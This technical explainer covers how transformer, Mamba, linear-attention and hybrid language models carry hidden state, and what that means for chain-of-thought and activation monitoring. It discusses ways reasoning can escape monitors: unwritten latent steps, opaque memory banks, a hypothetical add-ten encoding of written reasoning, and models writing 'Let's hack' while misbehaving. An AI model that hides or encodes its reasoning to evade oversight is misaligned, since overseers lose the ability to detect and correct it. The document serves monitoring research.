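# Monitoring the hidden state of recurrent and latent-reasoning language models

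## What counts as a language model's state

A language model is a neural network that reads text and continues it. Its state is the information it carries from one step of a conversation to the next. In a transformer, the standard design for large language models, anyone who has the model and the written record can rebuild the state. Some newer designs carry a block of numbers whose size stays fixed as the text grows. Others do part of their reasoning in numbers that they never convert into words. Developers who oversee a model by reading what it writes need to know how much of its work the writing leaves out, which depends on what the state is and where it comes from.

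### How a transformer processes text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-2 small as a running example. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and passes it through 12 layers in turn. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running sum at a given token position is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the newest position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The token stream is everything the model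 reads and writes as tokens, including any reasoning.

Attention passes information between token positions, but only from earlier positions to later ones. In each layer, every position produces three short vectors called a query, a key and a value. The model compares a position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The other half of the layer, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, processes each position separately.

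Transformer software stores the keys and values of all past tokens, at every layer, in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. With the cache, according to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), the attention work for a new token grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. But the cache takes up memory. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 136 kilobytes per token for Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model. By comparison, specifying one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes less than 16 bits.

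Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers now use it for oversight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) defines a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads this reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious or harmful behaviour. Other monitors use the model's internal numbers. Monitorability is how well an observer with a stated kind of access can detect a given property of the model's behaviour.

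### One state, two descriptions

Control engineers use "state" in an exact sense, which carries over to language models. The state is whatever the model carries forward that, together with later input, fixes its later behaviour. Random sampling is the one exception, since no state determines which token the dice will pick. The weights, meaning the numbers that the model learned in training, do not count as state because they stay constant through a conversation. (A few experimental models do update their weights as they read, and for them the updates belong to the state.)

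By this definition, a transformer's state has two descriptions. One is the text so far, since running the model on it gives the probabilities for the next token with no further information. The other is the KV cache, which Pakniyat proves is an exact internal state in the engineer's sense. If Xₙ is the cache after n tokens and w is the next token, one fixed function gives the new cache, Xₙ₊₁ = φ(Xₙ, w), and a second gives the new scores, η(Xₙ, w). Those scores equal the ones from a fresh run over the whole text.

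The proof relies on each position attending only to itself and earlier positions. Before the model converts attention scores into weights, it sets the score between any position and any later one to minus infinity, which gives a weight of exactly zero. Every other operation in a layer acts on one position at a time. A new token therefore doesn't change the first layer's outputs at earlier positions. The second layer then receives the same inputs at those positions, so its outputs there don't change either, and the same holds for every layer above it. The stored keys and values are therefore the same as those a fresh run would compute.

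The input text can also be recovered from a transformer's hidden activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different texts produce different internal representations. They ran billions of comparisons on six models, found no two texts with the same representation, and built an algorithm that reconstructs the input exactly. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that GPT-2 meets all the theorem's conditions.

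A transformer therefore keeps its state as readable text, but it also runs on a mass of numbers that nobody can understand by looking at them. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a kind of recurrent network, the older family of models that update a carried state at every step, but with no limit on the size of that state. Anyone who argues that transformers are easy to oversee because their memory is text, and that recurrent models are hard to oversee because their memory is numbers, starts from a false premise.

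### Reasoning tokens as carried state

If the text is the state, then a model's written reasoning is part of its working memory. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, base their account of written reasoning on this idea. They treat the model as a function M that takes the whole token sequence Sₖ and returns one more token, M(Sₖ), which is appended to Sₖ to form Sₖ₊₁. Only the token sequence carries over from one call to the next. They set the KV cache aside because it holds only what the model would otherwise recompute from the tokens. To handle random sampling, they count the random seed as part of the input.

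Their analogy is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down partial results, do some sums mentally without recording them, and perhaps use private abbreviations, so an onlooker could easily misread the board.

Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, in which each term is a sum of products of earlier terms. A program that computes one new term per call writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. It needs all the earlier terms to compute 42 (the sum is 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14), but a reader couldn't be sure of the rule from the list alone. Another program could compute two terms per call and write only the second. Written steps can therefore be necessary and still leave out much of the computation. A program could also add ten to every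 number it writes and subtract ten from every number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would be wrong about all of them.

This argument is conceptual. For evidence that written reasoning misleads, Levy and colleagues rely on other people's experiments, in which models left out factors that had influenced their answers, or reached correct answers after training on irrelevant reasoning text. These results show that the chain of thought is an unreliable explanation of a model's computation, but not how often the two differ in ordinary use. A model could learn the add-ten code, but the paper reports no case of a model using it. Levy and colleagues also raise the possibility that long training on human language pushes models towards using words in their ordinary sense. Korbak and colleagues put more weight on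 that tendency, and they cite models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" while misbehaving, which a monitor can catch without a complete account of the computation.

Tokens are not the only carrier of state in an ordinary transformer, because unwritten intermediate results also persist in the KV cache. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, describe these results as frozen by depth, since later tokens can use a layer's result only at higher layers. A result can return to the bottom of the stack for more processing only through a written token, so the model cannot keep building on unwritten work indefinitely.

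### The replay test

A thought experiment called the replay test helps sort the other designs. We stop a model partway through a conversation, delete every number it has carried forward, and run it again over the visible text with the same weights. If this reproduces the earlier state, the deleted numbers held nothing that the text and the weights did not already determine. The test needs no random seed for the written tokens because the text already contains them.

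**A transformer** passes this test, as Pakniyat proved. Qasim and colleagues checked this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with the cache and again without it, always taking the most probable token, and the outputs matched exactly. Some layers attend only to a recent window of text, and rebuilding their keys from the residual stream also requires each token's position in the window. That position is known, so the software only has to keep track of it.

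On real hardware the match is approximate. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition affects the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to servers that change the order depending on how many requests they are handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that ran the same prompt 1,000 times through Qwen3-235B, a large open model, without random sampling and got 80 different outputs. Higher numerical precision nearly removes the problem, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Rounding also affects the replay test less than the figure of 80 suggests, because the rerun takes its tokens from the record instead of choosing its own, so a rounding error cannot lead to a different text.

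Some auditing schemes already recompute activations from text. In *TOPLOC* (2025), a company that runs a model for customers supplies a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations, and a verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the recorded text to check that the activations agree. A fingerprint is used because the raw activations take up so much space. For 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each, the last layer of Llama 3.1-70B alone would fill 6.7 terabytes. An investigator who has the weights and the transcript doesn't need stored activations, because they can regenerate them months later and examine them with tools that did not exist when the text was produced. Karvonen and colleagues stress that a match shows only that the activations are consistent with the text, since someone could write the text by hand, run the model over it and get a perfect score.

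**Mamba**, the best-known state-space model, also passes, because its state can be recomputed from the text. Instead of a growing cache, each layer keeps a fixed-size array. At every token, the layer rescales the old contents and adds something computed from the new input. The array starts empty, so the same tokens always produce the same state. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) note in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a mathematically equivalent procedure yields Mamba's next token from the previous tokens alone. The recurrent state is therefore a compressed function of the text and adds no separate source of information. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, describe the residual stream as belonging to one token and the recurrent state as compressing everything up to that point. Models that mix such layers with attention also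 pass, since the text determines both kinds of memory.

If the transcript is lost, a transformer's activations still uniquely identify the text that produced them, but Mamba's state may not. That state is an array of fixed size and finite precision, so it has a finite number of possible values. For long enough texts, different ones must sometimes produce the same state, and no method could then tell from the state which of them the model had read.

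**A model with unwritten steps** is hard to classify. Coconut, a method from Meta, feeds a model's hidden vector back in as the next input, in place of a written token. The model of Wang and colleagues writes ordinary text but blends the previous step's top-layer vector into each new input. Neither process needs hidden randomness. Without it, the same text and procedure produce the same vectors and the same final state, so the model can pass the replay test exactly.

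But the replay has to follow the original procedure closely. Wang and colleagues' model normally takes the prompt as plain tokens and starts blending with the first token it generates. An auditor must therefore know where the prompt ended, and then process the generated part one token at a time, because each input depends on the vector before it. With Coconut, the auditor must also know how many unwritten steps took place and where.

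Suppose a latent-reasoning model solves a problem in twelve unwritten steps and then prints the answer. A perfect replay will regenerate all twelve vectors, but a person reading the transcript will still see only a question and an answer. The text determines the intermediate results without stating them.

**A state that outlives its transcript** cannot be recovered by rerunning the model on the current session's text. For example, an agent could save a block of numbers at the end of a session, and a new session could load the block without the old text. Two agents could then have identical transcripts but behave differently because they started from different blocks. Sheffield and colleagues discuss such a design, which they call an opaque memory bank, as one that developers might adopt in future.

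OpenAI's *Compaction* documentation describes a commercial feature that comes close to this. It shortens long conversations by returning an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning forward in fewer tokens. The documentation calls the item "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". It does not specify whether the encrypted content is text or something else, but this makes little practical difference to the developer who receives it. A plain-text summary, by contrast, becomes part of the new session's visible text, so the new state follows from what a reader can see, even if the summary has dropped or distorted something. Even with an opaque item, someone who has archived the old transcript and knows how the model produced the item can reproduce the state by replaying both sessions.

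### Three separate questions

These cases show that "hidden state" can refer to different worries. One is whether information is missing from the text, which the replay test determines. The result depends on which text the observer has. For example, a customer whose provider hides the chain of thought cannot replay even an ordinary transformer, although the provider can.

Another question is whether long reasoning is missing from the text. A successful replay doesn't rule this out, as the model with twelve unwritten steps shows. A more relevant measure is opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah introduced in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). A model's whole computation can be drawn as a network of small operations, each feeding the next. At some points in the network, a person could read what passes through. Opaque serial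 depth is the length of the longest path that avoids all of those points. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that Mamba's depth is only moderately greater than that of a comparable transformer, whereas 1,000 steps of Coconut multiply the depth of a single pass by 1,000. Both designs carry unreadable vectors from step to step, but Coconut's can support far more consecutive reasoning.

The remaining question, whether anyone can read the numbers, is independent of the other two. With an add-ten code like the one Levy and colleagues imagine, every step would be in the text, but people could not interpret them correctly. Conversely, DiffusionGemma, a Google model that refines a whole stretch of text over several rounds, has a high opaque serial depth on Sheffield and colleagues' measure because it passes vectors as well as words between rounds. Yet *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) argues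 that it keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, though future models with different training might not.

One basic tool for reading a model's internal numbers is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from them, such as whether the model is stating a falsehood. What such a tool detects depends heavily on its training labels. The forum essay *Reflections on Neuralese* considers a translator trained to recover, from a model's internal vectors, the request that prompted them. Even if it recovered every request correctly, it would translate a vector that meant "write this code faithfully" and one that meant "deceive the user while writing it" as the same request for secure code, so an overseer could not detect the deception from its output.

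A lens translates a vector of the model's internal numbers into scores over the vocabulary, so that researchers can see which words the vector is closest to expressing. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes the main versions. The logit lens takes a vector from an intermediate layer and applies the conversion that the model normally performs after the last layer. The tuned lens first applies a correction fitted to data. The Jacobian lens measures how small changes to the vector affect the final layer, averaged over many texts. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the two older lenses mainly estimate the next token, while the Jacobian lens captures how the vector influences the model's outputs.

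Wang and Reid illustrate the use of a lens with a prompt that asks which country lies north of the US state that contains the Space Needle. The answer is Canada, and they expect the model to get there by way of Seattle, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If a lens shows "Seattle" halfway through the model's layers, it has recovered an intermediate step that the model did not write out.

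Finding a step with the lens does not show that the model used it. For that, researchers need an intervention, which means deliberately changing the model's internal numbers to see the effect. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) lists the usual edits: adding the direction that stands for a word, removing it, or swapping it for another word's. In one of Wang and Reid's tests, the model's answer depends on an unstated country, and they replace Brazil with Mexico inside the model. If the model then uses Mexico in its reasoning, it should answer a question about the country's language with "Spanish". If the answer does not change, the lens may have picked up a trace that plays no part in producing it.

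## How Mamba, linear attention and hybrid models carry a fixed-size state

In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) treat the choice between a growing cache and a fixed-size recurrent state as a question of compression. Attention does not compress the text, which makes it effective but inefficient. A recurrent layer is efficient because its state is finite, but its effectiveness is limited by how well that state summarises the earlier text.

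### The state-space update

A Mamba layer splits its input into channels, and each channel supplies one number per token. Wang and Reid write the update as

sₜ = Aₜsₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜsₜ + Dₜxₜ

For a single channel, xₜ is the input at token t and yₜ is the output. The state sₜ is a list of N numbers, all zero before the first token. Aₜ sets how much of each old number is kept, Bₜ sets how strongly the input is added to each number, and Cₜ sets how much each number contributes to the output. Dₜ passes some of the input directly to the output. The output goes on towards the residual stream, while the state carries over to the next token.

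Suppose a channel has two places with survival factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and an input of 10 enters both at full strength. If the next two inputs are zero, the state goes from (10, 10) to (9, 5) and then to (8.1, 2.5). The first place keeps a trace of the input for much longer than the second. If Cₜ is then (1, 0), the layer reads only the first place and outputs 8.1.

Mamba computes each survival factor from a negative number a, which it learns for each place, and a positive step size Δ, which it computes from each token. The survival factor is e^(Δa), which always lies between 0 and 1, and the input enters with strength ΔB. With a = −1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old value and writes the new input at strength 0.1B. A step size of 3 keeps 5% and writes at strength 3B. These formulas come from treating the state as changing continuously and sampling it at each token. Gu and Dao's paper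 gives a slightly more elaborate formula for the write, but *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the released code uses the simpler one, and derives a justification for it.

### What selectivity adds

Older state-space models applied the same A, B and C at every token. Such a layer can learn to hold an input for a set number of steps, but it cannot hold a name while skipping the filler words around it. Gu and Dao's main change, which they call selectivity, was to compute Δ, B and C from the current input. A large Δ nearly resets the state and lets in the new token, while a small Δ leaves the state almost unchanged. B and C give finer control over what enters the state and what the layer reads from it. They kept A the same at every token because Δ already changes how much of the state survives each step.

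The Mamba paper shows that in the simplest case, with N = 1, a = −1 and B = 1, the update reduces to hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ, where h is the state and g is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token. Recurrent networks had used gates like this for years.

Gu and Dao tested the change on a task called Selective Copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens randomly spaced among irrelevant ones. Replacing an older, non-selective layer inside the Mamba block with the selective layer raised accuracy from 56.4% to 99.8%. In a plainer block without multiplicative gates, the same replacement raised it from 18.3% to 97.0%. The task is artificial and they chose it because it needs selection, so the results show that the mechanism works but don't measure how much it helps with ordinary text.

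Selectivity also makes it harder to predict how long the state retains an input. When the survival factors are constants, an observer can calculate how fast an input fades without running the model. In a selective layer, the fading depends on the tokens that follow, so the observer has to run the model on the specific text. Experiments are needed to establish what trained models forget in practice.

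The update is still linear in the old state. Aₜ and Bₜ depend on the layer's input at token t but not on the layer's sₜ₋₁, so the software can process many tokens of a prompt in parallel. Gu and Dao's optimized implementation keeps the state in a small, fast part of the chip's memory while it processes a sequence, and writes only the layer's outputs to main memory. A monitor that needs the state at every token of a prompt would therefore need modified or slower software.

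A Mamba-1 or Mamba-2 layer carries a buffer of recent inputs as well as the array. The layer first passes its inputs through a short convolution, a weighted sum of the current input and the few before it, so the software has to store those few inputs to process the next token. The buffer is part of the state, defined as whatever fixes later behaviour, and someone who saved only the array could not resume the model exactly. The buffer covers only the most recent tokens, so it can't hide much, but its size isn't always negligible. A window of four tokens would require three stored inputs per channel. In Mamba-1 2.8B, with 64 layers of 5,120 channels, that comes to about 983,000 numbers, nearly a fifth as many as in the recurrent array.

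### Linear attention as a matrix of stored pairs

Linear attention reaches almost the same update by modifying the transformer's attention. A transformer converts the matches between a query and the keys into weights that add up to one, which requires every match, so it has to keep the keys separate. Linear attention skips this conversion and uses the raw match between key and query as the weight. The output for a query q is then the sum of (kᵢ·q)vᵢ over all earlier tokens, where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i.

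Because this sum has no nonlinear step, the layer can add up the tokens first and apply the query afterwards. It keeps a single matrix S, the running sum of the products kᵢvᵢᵀ, and reads from it by computing Sᵀq. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a walkthrough by the developers of a program for serving language models, describes the key as the direction the layer writes in and the value as what it writes there.

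If each key has two numbers and each value has one, the matrix shrinks to a list of two numbers. Storing 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under the key (0, 1) gives the state (5, 7). To look up a key, the layer multiplies it with the state entry by entry and adds the results, so (1, 0) returns 5 and (0, 1) returns 7. Both answers are exact because the two keys are perpendicular.

Now the layer stores 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both earlier keys. Plain summation adds 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8), so the state becomes (11, 15). The key (1, 0) now returns 11 instead of 5, and (0, 1) returns 15 instead of 7. The new key returns 0.6 × 11 + 0.8 × 15 = 18.6 instead of 10.

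SGLang calls this crosstalk and gives its exact size. When the keys have length one, as they do here, a stored value leaks into another key's answer in proportion to the dot product of the two keys. The dot product of (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) is 0.6, so 60% of the new value ended up in the old answer. At most d keys of d numbers each can be mutually perpendicular, so the third key in two dimensions had to overlap with the others. A layer with 128-number keys can store at most 128 entries without crosstalk.

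The entry 11 contains no record of being 5 plus 6, which makes the memory harder to inspect. A KV cache has a separate place for every token, so an observer can look up where an entry came from. The matrix S has no token axis, so the final matrix alone does not separate the tokens' contributions. An auditor who has the text and the weights can recover them by replaying the text and recording each write.

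### The delta rule and gating

The delta rule reduces interference with other keys by writing only the difference between the new value and the value the state already returns for that key. Before storing 10 under (0.6, 0.8), the layer reads the state (5, 7) with that key and gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.6. The error is 1.4, so the layer adds 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 1.12), and the state becomes (5.84, 8.12). The new key now returns exactly 10. The key (1, 0) returns 5.84, which is much closer to its earlier value of 5 than the 11 it would return if the layer had added the full value.

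This example makes the delta rule look a little better than it is, because the old state happened to return something close to 10. If the new value were 100, the error would be 91.4, and the correction would raise the answer for (1, 0) by 54.84, compared with 60 under plain summation. The delta rule guarantees the right answer for the newest key if that key has length one, but it doesn't protect the answers for older keys.

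The delta rule helps most when a later statement in a text revises an earlier one. In SGLang's example, the first statement is that a man called Zhang San lives in Beijing, and the second is that he has moved to Shanghai. If both statements use the same key, summation stores a blend of the two cities, whereas the delta rule can replace Beijing with Shanghai. The layer also computes a strength β between 0 and 1 for each write. A β of 1 corrects the whole error, while a β of 0.5 would correct half of it, and the new key in the worked example would return 9.3.

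Neither method clears out old material that no later key resembles. Gating clears it by shrinking the old state before each write. Mamba-2 uses one survival factor for a whole head, a group of channels that share a state matrix. The newer variants differ mainly in the gate, as codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule with a single factor per head, while Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) has a separate factor for every channel of the key.

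With per-channel factors of 0.5 and 1, the state (5, 7) shrinks to (2.5, 7). It then returns 7.1 for the key (0.6, 0.8), which is 2.9 below the target of 10, so the corrected state is (4.24, 9.32). The new key still returns 10, but the key (1, 0) now returns 4.24. That value reflects both deliberate forgetting and accidental leakage, and we can't tell from it alone how much each contributed.

SGLang gives the full KDA update as

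Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and Diag(αₜ) multiplies each row of the state by its own survival factor. This has the same form as the state-space update. Everything in front of Sₜ₋₁ plays the part of Aₜ, the scaled key βₜkₜ plays the part of Bₜ, and the value is the input. In the ungated example, the first term turns (5, 7) into (−0.16, 0.12), which removes whatever the state held for the new key. The write then adds (6, 8) and gives (5.84, 8.12) again.

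Kimi K3, the large model that uses KDA, keeps every survival factor above e⁻⁵ (about 0.67%) so that the numbers stay within a range its chips can handle efficiently. One token therefore cannot completely erase a channel through the gate, though two in a row could cut it to less than 0.01% of its value. The decay also encodes word order, because earlier writes have passed through more gates and corrections than recent ones. K3 has no other encoding of position.

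### From Mamba-1 to Mamba-3

In Mamba-1, every channel has its own N survival factors. Mamba-2 uses one factor αₜ for the whole head, so the head's state becomes a matrix with the update hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜᵀ. This is linear attention with decay, where B is the key, x the value and C the query. Lahoti and colleagues say the change gives up some expressive power for simplicity and faster training, since the simpler update suits the matrix-multiplication hardware on modern chips.

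Mamba-2's form also lets an auditor trace a readout exactly to the inputs that produced it. Apart from the direct term Dₜxₜ, a head's output at token t is a weighted sum of the inputs at all tokens up to and including t. The weight on token i is Δᵢ(Cₜ·Bᵢ), multiplied by every survival factor between i and t. If each factor is 0.9, a write has 35% of its original strength ten tokens later. An auditor with the text and the model's parameters could compute these weights much as they would look up attention weights in a transformer. This tracing works for one layer at a time, because the inputs to higher layers already mix information from many tokens.

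Mamba-3 makes three changes to this update. One is that each step also includes the previous token's write:

hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + βₜBₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁ + γₜBₜxₜ

A number λ between 0 and 1, computed from the token, splits the weight between the two writes, and setting λ = 1 recovers Mamba-2. (The β here is not the delta rule's write strength.) Lahoti and colleagues found that using two writes, together with constants added to B and C, could replace the short convolution. The software must still store the previous token's input, so a little extra state remains.

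Mamba-3 also lets the state rotate. In Mamba-2, a survival factor between 0 and 1 can shrink a stored number but never flip its sign, which makes some simple tasks hard, such as tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A rotating state can do this by starting at (1, 0) and making a half turn at every 1. After the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, it has turned three times and points to (−1, 0), which means odd. In Lahoti and colleagues' tests, Mamba-3 solved arithmetic tasks of this kind almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 and a version of Mamba-3 without rotation did no better than guessing.

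The rotation makes the state harder to inspect. Mamba-3's software rotates the B and C vectors rather than the stored array, by an angle that accumulates over the text. The same content written at two different tokens can therefore lie in different directions in the array. Wang and Reid had to convert the state into the current token's coordinates before applying a lens to it.

The remaining change is optional and lets the model make several writes to the state at once for each token, typically four. When a recurrent model generates text, the chip spends most of its time moving the state in and out of memory. Lahoti and colleagues calculate that Mamba performs about 2.5 operations per byte moved, on hardware that could perform about 295. The extra writes use some of that idle capacity without enlarging the state or noticeably slowing generation.

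At 1.5 billion parameters, standard Mamba-3 and its multi-write variant scored 0.6 and 1.8 percentage points higher than Gated DeltaNet, respectively, on an average of language tasks. The multi-write variant with a state dimension of 64 also predicted text as well as Mamba-2 with 128, so the size of a state is a poor guide to how much useful information it holds.

### How large the states are

The size of the recurrent state determines how much a monitor has to store and read. Mamba-2 2.7B has 64 layers with a residual stream of 2,560 numbers, according to Wang and Reid. Each layer doubles the width to 5,120 channels, and each channel has a state of 128 numbers. The recurrent state is therefore 64 × 5,120 × 128, or about 41.9 million numbers. Mamba-1 2.8B has the same number of layers and channels but only 16 numbers per channel, for a total of about 5.2 million.

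Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of similar size, has 32 layers of width 2,560 and stores both a key and a value in each, so its cache holds 32 × 2,560 × 2 = 163,840 numbers per token. Mamba-2's state is as large as Pythia's cache for 256 tokens, and Mamba-1's is as large as the cache for 32. At 2,048 tokens, the length of the passages Pythia was trained on, its cache holds eight times as many numbers as Mamba-2's state and 64 times as many as Mamba-1's.

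Mamba-2's state holds 41.9 million numbers, about as many as a transformer's cache holds for a paragraph or two of text, but this is far more than it takes to store the text itself. At 16 bits per number, the state has enough raw space to list more than 40 million tokens from a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's. Nothing suggests that a trained model could come near this. Each layer writes by adding overlapping vectors and reads by taking weighted sums, so stored items interfere with each other long before the bits run out. But the state's fixed size alone isn't enough to rule out that it still contains a particular sentence.

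The state has grown much more slowly than the models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as Mamba-2 2.7B. Its 69 KDA layers each have 96 heads, and each head keeps a 128 × 128 matrix, for a total of about 108.5 million numbers. That is 2.6 times as many as in Mamba-2 2.7B's state. Each KDA layer also has three short-convolution buffers, as codepointer notes.

### Hybrids carry both kinds of memory

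K3 can work with a state of that size because it is a hybrid, with some recurrent layers and some attention layers that have a KV cache. The attention layers can look up individual earlier tokens, and the recurrent layers reduce memory use. SGLang estimates that a request of one million tokens needs about 27 gigabytes of cache on one graphics processor with K3's 24 attention layers, and would need about 105 gigabytes if all 93 layers used attention. Both estimates assume multi-head latent attention (MLA), a compressed form of attention that stores one short vector per token in place of full keys and values.

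A monitor for such a model has to cover both a recurrent state of fixed size and a cache that grows with the text. When K3 runs on eight processors, each holds about 54 megabytes of recurrent state and a cache that grows by about 27 kilobytes per token. The two are equal in size at around 2,000 tokens, and at a million tokens the cache is 500 times larger.

A monitor that reads only the recurrent state or only the attention cache of a hybrid model can miss information. Suppose a user mentions a password early in a long session. 50,000 tokens later, the recurrent layers may have lost nearly all trace of it, while its entries in the cache remain available to the attention layers. Wang and Reid applied their lenses to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid of Mamba-2, attention and expert layers. They describe their combined readout as incomplete because it covered the residual stream and the recurrent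 state but not the attention cache.

A cache also keeps its earlier entries, so an investigator who arrives at token 10,000 can still examine the keys and values from token 500. The recurrent state from token 500 is gone by then, because the layer has overwritten it thousands of times. K3's state takes up 54 megabytes on each of eight processors, so saving a copy at every token would produce about 432 gigabytes for every thousand tokens. Rerunning the model on the saved text to recover an earlier state takes far fewer resources.

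Commercial servers keep some snapshots to reduce costs. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, a server can process that text once and reuse the result. This is simple with a KV cache because later tokens don't change earlier entries. With a recurrent state, the first request to continue from it would overwrite it, so SGLang stores the state after the shared text as a read-only checkpoint and gives each request its own copy. Kimi (2026) also says in its K3 announcement that KDA makes this kind of reuse harder, and that its own service finds reusable text for more than 90% of input in coding work. A monitor could read the state at these checkpoints, though servers place them for efficiency and not where something suspicious happens.

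K3 carries a conversation from one turn to the next through text rather than through its recurrent state. According to Kimi's model card, developers should send back the model's complete earlier messages, including its written reasoning, with each new request. In the card's example, the model's reasoning lists five numbers, its answer gives three of them, and the user then asks for the other two. The model can answer because the request contains the old reasoning as text. The server may restore a checkpoint of the state to save time, but the text is enough to rebuild the state, so K3 used in this way passes the replay test.

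### Which current models use these layers

Some of the largest models with downloadable weights are now hybrids. Kimi's model card lists 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers for K3, a ratio of almost three to one. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, reports that K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps all 69 KDA layers and changes only the attention. A learned component now selects at most 2,048 earlier positions for each query to read. Tokens it skips at one step stay available for later steps, so a monitor cannot ignore them. Raschka also lists KDA among the components of GLM-5.3-Flash, another recent open model.

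Alibaba's Qwen team uses the same proportion with a different recurrent layer. The model card for the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 describes 92 layers in 23 groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. The card lists 128 value heads with a dimension of 128. If each value head has its own 128 × 128 matrix, the recurrent state contains about 145 million numbers. The smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses the same three-to-one pattern over 48 layers with sparse attention, according to SemiAnalysis.

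NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family uses Mamba-2 and fewer attention layers. It also has many mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few small networks chosen from a large set and carry nothing from one token to the next. Lockwood's reference page lists 40 Mamba-2 layers, 40 expert layers and 8 attention layers in the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a similar hybrid with 550 billion parameters. Wang and Reid fitted state lenses to 23 of the 52 blocks in the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 model.

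| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 69 KDA | 24 MLA | 2.9 to 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 KDA | 24 sparse | 2.9 to 1 |
| Qwen3.8 (2.4 trillion parameters) | 69 Gated DeltaNet | 23 gated | 3 to 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 sparse | 3 to 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 | 5 to 1 |

The Next Web (2026) reported in August that the Qwen team plans to build its next generation, Qwen4, on the Flash-Next design. The team says it is concerned about the cost of running agents over very long texts, where a fixed-size state saves the most.

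## What a fixed-size state keeps and what it forgets

The fixed-size state of a recurrent model looks like an attractive target for a monitor because, if the model has only recurrent layers, the state holds everything the model can still use from the conversation. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* describes the hidden state as a recurrent model's only access to its context. An observer who could decode the whole state would know which earlier information could still affect the model's behaviour. Researchers can also edit the state. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) introduced state steering, which tries to control a recurrent model by changing its compressed state.

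### What the claim assumes

The claim depends on the state being the only route from earlier text to later output. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) defines a fixed-state model in a way that guarantees this. The model has a finite set of possible states, a rule that turns the current state and the next token into a new state, and a rule that turns a state into an output token. Mamba fits the definition if "state" includes the arrays in every layer and the small buffers of recent inputs.

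The claim also assumes that the model doesn't see the old text again. An agent that can reopen a file or search its own notes can recover what its state has lost, so a monitor would have to cover the files and notes too. Even if the state holds all the information, an observer may not be able to decode it, so a probe can fail to find a password that the state still contains.

A transformer's KV cache is complete in the same sense. The recurrent state's advantage is that it is smaller than the cache, but only for longer texts.

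### Where hybrids break it

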